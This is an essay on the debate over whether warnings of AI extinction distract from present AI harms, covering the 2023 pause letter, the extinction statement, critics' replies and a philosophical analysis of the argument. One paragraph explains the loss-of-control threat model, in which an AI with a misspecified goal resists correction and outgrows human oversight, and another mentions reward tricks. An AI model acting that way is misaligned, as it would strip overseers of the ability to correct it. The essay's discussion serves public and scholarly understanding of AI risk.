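# The argument that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms

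## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the two research communities

In the spring of 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company heads publicly warned that artificial intelligence could one day wipe out humanity. Scholars and campaigners who study the damage AI already does in police work, health care or employment answered that such warnings draw lawmakers, journalists and funders away from that damage. Philosophers now call this the distraction argument. It is the causal claim that public concern about catastrophe reduces the effort to address present harms. A person can accept or reject it regardless of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

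An open letter in March and a one-sentence statement in May provoked the quarrel. Most of those who argued about them came from two research communities that had developed over the same years with little contact.

### The pause letter

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded the non-profit Future of Life Institute in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale disaster. Its pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest language model, on 14 March. The letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write common safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Companies could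 go on selling and improving the systems they already had.

The pause letter asked four questions. Should people let machines flood the channels of information with propaganda and falsehood? Should they automate all jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should they build nonhuman minds that might outnumber, outwit and replace them? Should they risk losing control of civilisation? The first two concern things that were beginning to happen in 2023, or that people feared within a few years, while the last two concern systems that did not exist. The institute's proposed remedies were also mixed. It wanted tracking of large computing clusters and public money for safety research, as well as watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and a system of auditing and certification.

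The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, but it apparently became public on 28 March. Some later accounts give 22 March as the day of publication, but the letter's first critics put its appearance on Tuesday 28 March, and Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported it as news early on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that someone shared the text on social media while it was still under embargo, before the institute had finished checking names, and that pranksters added false signatures. This leak probably explains the discrepancy.

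More than 1,100 people had signed by the next morning. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May, and by 2026 the total was 31,810. Prominent signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the economist Daron Acemoglu; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk, who drew most of the attention. The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, but Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in the drafting (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, 2023).

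Signing the pause letter did not always mean agreeing with it. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 of the earliest signatories, heard from 37 and spoke with 21 of those. Almost none had signed in the hope of an actual six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Those interviewed signed because of the speed of AI development and worries about misinformation, jobs and the concentration of power. This is a student paper without peer review, and three quarters of the people contacted did not reply, so we cannot infer from it how the thousands of other signatories felt. But it is enough to show that the signatories were not a single camp preoccupied with extinction.

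The letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and cites twelve works in a footnote. The first is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper criticised the push to build ever larger language models, arguing that they harm the environment, reproduce prejudice and make statistical pattern-matching look like understanding. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's work on ethical AI, and the paper contributed to Gebru's dismissal from the company. All four objected to the letter in a joint reply, published on 31 March by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded (DAIR, 2023). They accepted some of the recommendations, including watermarking, but called the letter's main concern a fantasy that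 hides what companies are doing now.

Tegmark answered that a citation only means the cited authors endorse that one sentence. This is a poor defence here, because the sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, and the four authors had complained that such systems are imaginary.

### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton left Google on 1 May 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023), which cited the *New York Times*. Hinton had helped to popularise backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all neural networks. He gave his age, 75, as one reason for leaving. The other, Sara Brown reported from a talk he gave that week, was that he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He feared misinformation in the near term and, eventually,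 a threat to humanity.

Four weeks later he was the first to sign a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. It consists of one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories that day. They included the heads of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Russell signed again, and Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. The organisers remarked that no leader of Meta had signed.

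The pause would have meant six months without training for the leading companies. The extinction statement committed its signatories to nothing, so the three laboratory heads, none of whom appears among the pause letter's prominent signatories, could sign it and carry on as before. It also does not mention present harms. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety did call it crucial to address the damage people already feel, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment among the immediate risks. But newspapers printed the one-sentence statement, and few readers will have seen the press release. Bender replied the same day that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices.

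### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Present harms are documented damage from AI in use, such as biased decisions, wrongful arrests, exploited workers, surveillance and fake sexual images.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours in an overcrowded cell. Face-recognition software had wrongly matched him to a man who stole watches from a shop in 2018. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* reproduces the account of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams and describes his arrest as the first publicly reported one of this kind. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his lawsuit also alleged that the detective misled the judge by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and that the city had no policy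 on the use of face recognition. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change how its police use the technology, White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

The other case harmed far more people, none of whom knew it. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, the physician Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program did not take race as an input. It scored patients by how much their treatment would probably cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. They made up 17.7 per cent of the patients whom the program enrolled automatically. Obermeyer's team calculated that the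 share would be 46.5 per cent if equally ill patients had equal chances of being enrolled.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, and existential risk is its extreme form, up to extinction. Few writers keep the terms apart. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that Bengio used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms, and that one of his critics, Joy Buolamwini, shifted between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not neutral, though it criticises both sides on this point. The paper uses "existential" only for extinction, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia.

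The route to catastrophe that someone has in mind matters a good deal. One route is misuse, in which people use AI to do something terrible. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of a 2022 experiment in which researchers made a system for designing medicines seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It produced thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. Such misuse does not require an AI that has its own purposes or is cleverer than a person.

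Loss of control is the other route, and it takes more steps. Designers cannot state exactly what they want, so a system ends up with a goal slightly different from the one they intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, gathers resources and stops anyone from changing the goal. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to spread this idea, calls it instrumental convergence. Such a system would therefore resist correction, and if it could also improve its own abilities until they far exceeded ours, nobody could correct it. Each step is open to dispute, and critics who speak of science fiction generally mean this argument rather than the one about weapons.

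### Two research communities

AI safety researchers started from that second argument. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, developed it in the 2000s and 2010s, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide audience. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 introduced the worry to mainstream computer scientists, and Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research around the same time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose first author was Dario Amodei, recast the worry as a set of engineering problems. Its five problems include how to supervise a system that produces too much work to check, and how to stop a system from earning its reward by a trick. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to August 2016.

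*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* reported in 2021 that AI safety still had no conference of its own and met in workshops at the large machine-learning conferences. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes four channels through which the field's members learned from one another: an online community of web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. Much of the money came from philanthropists in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a given sum does the most good. The largest of these funders was Open Philanthropy, which is financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is among the most important moral aims. The Stochastic Parrots authors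 were referring to longtermism when they called the pause letter's ideology dangerous.

AI ethics researchers came from computer science too, but also from law, sociology and the study of science and technology. They ask whose interests a system serves and who is responsible when it fails. The best-known early result is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. The field's main conference is on fairness, accountability and transparency, and its institutes include AI Now, founded in 2017, Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have been its main philanthropic backers.

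Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how far apart the two communities stand in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. In the network of co-authors, 83.1 per cent of links joined people in the same category. They also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between them. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the effect comes from a few very prolific authors. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent fell into the mixed category, although a single keyword can put someone there.

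*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, sorted papers by how they treat the other field and found that 95.4 per cent do not engage with it. Of the remaining 163, only 32 attack it outright, and these come disproportionately from the ethics side. The fight over distraction took place in open letters, in interviews and on social media, among a fairly small number of well-known people.

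Some of those people fit neither camp. Kasirzadeh herself, a philosopher who writes on AI ethics, signed the extinction statement, as did Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI. Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of China's Beijing AI Principles, signed both documents. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote on Twitter the day after the pause letter came out that it made existing harms harder to tackle. Less than two years later, he and Deborah Raji, a specialist in auditing algorithms, were among the contributors to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut may be the hardest to place. She had co-written a paper on how present-day AI could worsen climate change or the danger of nuclear war, and she objected when the pause letter cited it in a footnote. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence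 to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters.

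## What the critics claimed in 2023 and since

Three days after the pause letter came out, DAIR published a short reply that already contained most of what later critics would argue. Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell complained that the letter addressed none of the harm AI systems were doing at the time. They wrote that companies exploit workers and take huge amounts of data to make products that enrich a few, and that machine-generated text and images repeat old forms of oppression and pollute the supply of information. They also objected that a few people are gathering power, which makes society less equal. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote.

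"None" is too strong, since the watermarks that the pause letter asked for, and that DAIR welcomed, are a remedy for synthetic media.

DAIR called for regulation that forces companies to be open. It said that people should always know when they are looking at synthetic media, that developers should document and disclose their training data and model designs, and that whoever builds a system should answer for what it produces. It also wanted a say for the people most affected by AI, such as migrants at automated borders, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output. Much of this was compatible with the pause letter's requests for audits and liability. The two sides disagreed more sharply over who should decide. The pause letter opposed leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". DAIR agreed, but added that academics who depend on Silicon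 Valley's money should not make them either.

### The critics of May to November 2023

Hinton's departure from Google in May set off the next round of criticism. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, had organised protests inside Google against a Pentagon drone contract and says the company forced her out in 2019, which Google denies. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she argued that Hinton's warnings distract people from problems that are real and "much harder to solve" than war games about an imaginary machine. Her main example was that a handful of corporations decide what AI gets built and whom it serves. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker found this stunning, because the people AI harms now, including Black people, disabled people and precarious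 workers, may well experience that harm as a threat to their existence. In June she called the extinction scenario a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that hijacks attention from the problem regulation must solve.

On 15 May 2023, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote in *No need to wait for the future* that dwelling on imagined catastrophes "diverts attention from real ethical dangers posed now by AI". Their examples were a recruitment program that prefers men for computing jobs because most of the computer experts in its data are men, and ChatGPT's answers on the programmers' website Stack Overflow, which banned them because they looked human but were often wrong. They also cited an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of cooling water a day.

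In June the board of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, made a similar case in The Conversation, but more politely. The board members said it was not their place to tell anyone not to worry about "the more exotic risks". They listed ten present challenges, from the manipulation of voters to the market power of a few companies, and complained that the focus on extinction "deviates our attention" from them. They also raised dangers unrelated to AI, such as the 3.6 billion people who are highly vulnerable to climate change. An article in the magazine *Noema* that July raised similar concerns about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Most critics say the warnings distract from AI's present harms, but some say they distract from every other serious problem.

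The same month, Ryan-Mosley (2023), in *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, described RightsCon, a large digital rights conference in Costa Rica where everyone was talking about AI. Swoboda and colleagues summarise what two speakers told her. Gebru called the extinction story a diversion tactic of people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked people to focus on AI's known problems, such as amplified misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. Deborah Raji also said in June that the science-fiction story "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute wrote in *New Scientist* that the claims of extinction were scary because they were "significantly reshaping and redirecting conversations about the impacts of AI", not because they were true.

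*Nature* then took the critics' side in an unsigned editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes the headline and disputes it. The AI Now Institute reproduces the passage containing the editors' two complaints. The first is that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop it, to benefit from it and control it. This competition, they argue, encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation, both of which help technology companies. They add that countries are already racing to build military AI, which makes a catastrophic war more likely. The second complaint is that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules. The editors quote Amba Kak, AI Now's director, who said that letters from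 industry leaders are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

The editors fear that talk of one catastrophe may encourage competition and so help to cause another, a war with AI weapons. That is itself a reason to worry about catastrophic risk, though not about a rogue machine.

Bender returned to the subject in August in a Scientific American opinion article written with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research. The magazine reprinted *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in its February 2024 issue as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". Hanna and Bender begin with wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software, fake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They then argue that corporate laboratories publish research reports that outsiders cannot check, because the companies keep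 the training data secret. People who fear extinction cite these reports as proof that the machines are becoming intelligent, and so the reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". One example is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to find signs of intelligence in GPT-4. Hanna and Bender also criticize the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, saying that they were toothless and hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of real ones.

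The critics' argument depends on the quality of the evidence in the reports. If the reports are as bad as the critics say, regulators are making a mistake by relying on them, whatever else they do with their time. But if some of the reports are sound, the influence the critics describe is simply experts informing officials.

Buolamwini's statement, from October, is the one that mentions money and law. She objected to people "minimizing existing AI harms" by calling hypothetical ones more important, because this "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her charge is narrower than the others because she objects to ranking one kind of harm above another, and someone could warn of catastrophe without doing that. Hinton's remark about Gebru is a clear example of such ranking. The extinction statement is a less clear one, because it puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear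 war but does not compare extinction with bias.

The complaint about who gets to speak became more prominent in November, when the British government held a summit on the safety of frontier AI. Civil society groups had written to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to protest their exclusion. In *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, Myers West and Kak complained that discussions of AI are usually far removed from how people use it or suffer from it.

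### Four ways to divert effort

The critics agree that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, but they describe at least four ways this could happen.

The simplest version of the argument is that warnings of catastrophe use up attention. Newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so attention to extinction leaves less for face recognition. This assumes that the attention would otherwise have gone to face recognition, and not to football or the budget.

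Officials' views of the danger can affect who gets to meet them. A minister who thinks the danger is a rogue superintelligence will probably invite the people who build the most powerful models and those who study how to control them, but may not invite a lawyer who represents wrongly arrested men. This can happen even while public interest in every kind of AI harm is rising.

The distraction would be most concrete in law and funding. Legislators might write rules for the few largest models and leave out the software that landlords and police departments buy. Foundations might fund research on controlling AI instead of legal aid, and voters might never notice either choice.

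The last claim is that the warnings create hype and displace blame. Warning that AI could overpower humanity also advertises it as extraordinarily capable, which may attract more investment. The warnings also make the machine sound responsible. The DAIR statement objected to this in particular: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

Hype fits the distraction argument less well than it seems to. If the warnings attract investment and lead companies to deploy more biased software, the critics can fairly complain that the warnings add to present harms, but not that they divert effort from them. Displaced blame fits better, because a regulator who treats a chatbot as the culprit is less likely to fine its maker.

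Swoboda and colleagues sort the effects differently, into increased hype and investment, executives who dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, companies that steer public debate towards the future, and political leaders who aim their bills at future systems. They leave out blame, which DAIR emphasized.

| Who | When | What the warnings draw away | From what | Mechanism |
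|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR | March 2023 | Public debate and the blame due to companies | Exploited workers, synthetic media, concentrated power | Attention; hype and blame |
| Whittaker, in Fast Company and elsewhere | May and June 2023 | Attention, including that of regulators | Corporate control of AI | Attention |
| Wachter and Mittelstadt | May 2023 | Attention | Bias, misinformation, environmental damage | Attention |
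| Raji | June 2023 | Practical work | Problems that people could start on now | Attention |
| Aitken | June 2023 | Conversation about AI's effects | Responsible development | Attention |
| Kaltheuner | June 2023 | Not specified | Misinformation, biased data, loss of privacy | None: she ranks priorities |
| ELLIS board members, in The Conversation | June 2023 | Attention, and room for other researchers' views | Ten challenges from today's AI | Attention; access |
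| *Nature*'s editors | June 2023 | Support for regulation, and other communities' place in the debate | Societal harms of AI | Hype; access |
| Hanna and Bender | August 2023 | Regulators' attention | Discrimination, surveillance, wage theft | Attention; hype |
| Buolamwini | October 2023 | Money and legislators' attention | Existing harms | Law and funding |

The critics say most about attention and least about law and money, although claims about law and money would be the easiest to check. The articles by DAIR, Wachter and Mittelstadt, the ELLIS board, and Hanna and Bender give no example of a bill, grant or investigation that anyone abandoned over fears of extinction. This was hardly a fault in 2023, since DAIR was answering a letter three days old and all four articles are short opinion pieces meant to warn of a danger. But the critics state as fact that the diversion is already happening.

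### Four claims that critics make beside it

Critics usually make the distraction argument alongside four other claims, often in the same paragraph. A reader convinced by one of those claims may assume that it also supports the distraction argument.

Some critics claim that the catastrophe is impossible or very unlikely. Wachter and Mittelstadt write that we are not on a path to machines that surpass human intelligence, "assuming such a thing is even possible". Whittaker sees no evidence that large models have a spark of consciousness and points out that we can still unplug the servers. The arguments about loss of control do not depend on consciousness, only on what a system does. This is a disagreement about what machines will be able to do and whether people could stop them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the arguments that guests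 made on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that the two sides on existential risk differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, and rarely about present facts. Those forecasts don't show whether the warnings take legislators' time away from present harms.

Another claim is that people who are suffering now should come first. Kaltheuner's remarks at RightsCon, as Swoboda and colleagues report them, fit this claim better than the claim about distraction. So does *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the day after the extinction statement. It argues that other AI risks are as important as a rogue system and much more urgent, since a "rogue human" with AI could do the same damage at a much earlier stage. This argument about priority would hold even if the extinction statement had no effect on anybody.

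Many critics also doubt that the people who warn are sincere. Gebru's phrase about a diversion tactic implies a motive, and Kak told *The Atlantic*, in an interview quoted by the AI Now Institute, that the companies are really scared of "Regulation today". An op-ed in Undark compared the company heads who signed the extinction statement with Oppenheimer. As reprinted in The Wire Science, it said their alarm should worry us, "but not for the reasons the signatories imagine". Bad motives would explain why someone tried to distract the public, but they would not show that the attempt worked. An honest warning can also push a more urgent matter off the agenda by accident.

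The last claim is that longtermism is a harmful ideology. DAIR's authors describe it as a vision in which enhanced posthumans colonise space and create trillions of digital people. They were appalled that a footnote in the pause letter listed eugenics among things that are only "potentially catastrophic", when eugenics has done real harm since the nineteenth century. Their objection, even if justified, doesn't establish whether longtermists have changed any government's budget.

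Someone can accept the distraction argument and reject all four of the other claims. Anna, a hypothetical employee of a parliamentary committee, thinks that humanity could lose control of AI within her lifetime, that an unborn person matters as much as a living one, and that Hinton and Bengio are sincere. She has no objection to longtermism. But she accepts the distraction argument because last year her committee cancelled its inquiry into police use of face recognition to hear about superintelligence instead, and nobody has rescheduled it.

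Ben runs a charity for people whom automated systems have wrongly refused benefits. He considers superintelligence a fantasy, thinks his clients have a far stronger claim on the state than anyone not yet born, and believes company heads sign warnings to make their products seem impressive. He finds longtermism cold and a little sinister. But since the letters came out, journalists who call him about extinction have also asked about benefits, and a bill he had pushed for years has found a sponsor. So he rejects the distraction argument, though he still holds all four views.

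Neither of them contradicts themselves, and any one of their opinions could change without creating a contradiction. Ben might decide that the company heads are sincere after all, and his bill would still have its sponsor. He would change his mind about distraction if he learned that the bill would have found a sponsor sooner had nobody mentioned extinction.

### Restatements and revisions since 2024

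Jecker (2024), a paper on the headline-grabbing nature of existential risk, brought the argument into the peer-reviewed literature of medical ethics. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Nancy Jecker, a philosopher and bioethicist, argued that news outlets prefer distant disasters because they want clicks, and that technology leaders with money in AI know public fear of such disasters can draw attention away from present harms. Her examples of those harms include AI-generated child sexual abuse material, exploited labour in poorer countries and misinformation in an election year.

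Two other versions of the argument, both from 2024, appear in Swoboda and colleagues' paper. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who is not the Margaret Mitchell of the Stochastic Parrots paper, told *El País* that loss of control was very unlikely and that concentrating on it takes the focus away from what matters now. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that politicians too use existential risk to draw attention away from their own failure to deal with the problems AI is already causing.

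Bender and Hanna turned their article into a book, *The AI Con*, in May 2025. It takes much the same position on doomsday as DAIR did in 2023, that those who promise a machine paradise and those who fear a machine apocalypse believe in the same imaginary product and both help to sell it. A month earlier, Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor had made a different argument in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and they take catastrophic risks seriously enough to propose making society more resilient to them. But they oppose drastic measures that only make sense if superintelligence is coming, such as keeping powerful models in very few hands. They argue that such measures will make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their objection is to the effects of the measures themselves, so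 it would remain even if the public paid full attention to present harms.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decisions, revised the argument further in its September 2025 position paper, *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*. A changed version by Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp appears in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp say that their organisation takes long-term risks seriously, and they accept that work on accountability now and research on safety later could in theory inform each other. They object to the calculations longtermists use to compare the two.

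That arithmetic multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. Suppose the future could hold ten thousand trillion people, and some project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The project then saves ten million lives on average. A programme certain to save one million living people would rank below it, as would nearly anything else a government might do for its citizens. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that one framework "is designed to override the other", and that real dialogue is impossible while longtermists reason like this. They add that the probabilities, unlike the odds of a coin toss, are only experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened. Human rights do not fit into the sum at all, since no benefit elsewhere, however large, can outweigh the violation of one person's dignity.

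This version is more careful than the one DAIR published, and it explains why the two concerns might compete in principle. But it applies only to people who set their priorities by this sum, and most of the early signatories whom the MIT students interviewed had signed because of more immediate worries. The sum can also be large without counting unborn people. If AI had a one in a hundred chance of killing the eight billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths would be eighty million, which could reasonably alarm a politician with no interest in the far future.

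Müller and Spielkamp's second objection starts from the longtermists' own concern with catastrophe. They argue that violations of human rights can erode democracy, that weak democracies fail to cooperate, and that countries that cannot cooperate are helpless against a catastrophe. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as a rogue AI, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because a long chain of causes is hard to model. They admit that it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is. If they are right about the route to collapse, someone whose only aim is to prevent extinction has a reason to care about present harms.

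Their colleague Nicolas Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, returned to the question of motive in April 2026. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by exaggerating a future danger, so that the present one looks small and they seem to be the only people able to control what they have made. Even the nuclear industry, he says, always played down the risk of disaster. He also says that before 2023, official documents such as a European Commission text of 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of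 the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. By his account, she pushed a few months later to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

Kayser-Bril thinks it unlikely that the executives planned this in a secret meeting. He says they probably saw that the story worked and pushed ahead with it. But he treats the people behind the two warnings as one group with one plan. He notes that none of the executives who asked for a moratorium stuck to it, and he credits the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two only signed the statement, as hundreds of others did, and neither is a prominent name on the pause letter. Musk, his main example, did sign the pause letter. Kayser-Bril's evidence that Musk distracts people on purpose is from 2013, when, by his account, Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport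 system that existed only in theory, to block California's plans for a high-speed train.

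## What it takes to show that one concern diverts effort from another

Most critics made the distraction argument in a few lines of an interview or an opinion piece, and few set out its steps. Among the podcast guests whose reasoning Koçak and colleagues mapped, only one argued that speculative talk obscures the harm AI already does. The most careful attempt to write the steps down is by Swoboda and colleagues, who think the argument fails. They published it in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025, after circulating a first version in January. One of the seven authors, Uuk, works for the institute that issued the pause letter. They say they attribute the premises to no particular critic and care more about clarity than exact interpretation, so a flaw in their version may not be a flaw in what Gebru or Whittaker meant.

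### The argument in premises

The January version runs roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while asking to regulate themselves;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders aim their legislative proposals at AI that may exist one day.
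2. If such talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of today's AI.
3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The argument is valid, meaning its conclusion must be true if both premises are. It has the same form as "it is raining; if it is raining, the match is off; so the match is off". Anyone who rejects the conclusion must dispute a premise.

As written, though, the argument is easier to refute than it needs to be. Its first premise asserts all four effects, so it is false if any one is missing. Someone who thinks that talk of extinction has not increased investment, but has led ministers to hold many meetings with AI executives, would have to reject the argument as stated. They could still complain that such talk distracts from present harms. The argument is better read as four separate arguments, any one of which would be enough to establish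 the conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues examine the effects one at a time, so they do not exploit this weakness.

The list also omits the simplest route, in which the warnings take up reporters' and legislators' time without any help from companies. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Raji seem to have had this route in mind. Swoboda and colleagues deal with it only when they discuss the second premise, where they reply that attention and resources "are not always zero-sum", meaning that one problem's gain need not be another's loss. This reply leaves open how often one problem does gain at another's expense.

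The claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms also doesn't specify how much effort is diverted. If the loss of one journalist's afternoon counts as distraction, the claim is almost certainly true and hardly worth arguing about. If the loss has to be large enough to matter to people like Robert Williams, somebody has to measure it.

### Three questions about each effect

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each alleged effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms. An effect supports the critics' argument only if all three are true.

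Funding for generative AI nearly octupled between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the authors see no evidence that warnings of catastrophe caused the increase. They think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the investors, and that the rush to build AI then alarmed people. Even if the warnings had attracted the money, some of it could have paid for work on present problems. Observing that investment and talk of extinction rose together shows that investment increased, but not that the warnings caused the increase or that it took effort away from present harms.

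Their answers for all four effects were these:

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did the warnings cause it? | Would it divert effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype and investment | Yes, investment rose steeply | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not established |
| Executives dominate policy discussions | They are prominent, but so are academics and others | More likely their existing power and wealth | Lobbying for self-regulation could, but it is common in business anyway |
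| Companies frame debate around the future | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics | Somewhat, if they talk only of future systems and play down current harms |
| Leaders legislate for future systems | Recent laws suggest otherwise | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

The paper's answers about causation are its weakest part. It explains the dominance of executives by pointing out that tobacco and energy executives also had great influence on policy, and that they usually played risks down. That is a good reason to think AI executives would have been influential without any talk of extinction, but it doesn't show that the talk didn't increase their influence. An executive who could already see a minister twice a year may have begun to see one every month because of it.

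As evidence of how companies frame the debate, the authors cite a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. They infer that the company would rather suppress talk of any harm than use extinction as a distraction. But a company can silence its staff and still have its chief executive give speeches about the distant future. On legislation, they cite Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of a Californian bill about catastrophic risk, but the veto is little evidence of how many hours the legislature had spent on the bill.

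They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", because attention to immediate concerns has not decreased and in some cases has grown. This conclusion is modest, since a claim can be true even if nobody has given good evidence for it.

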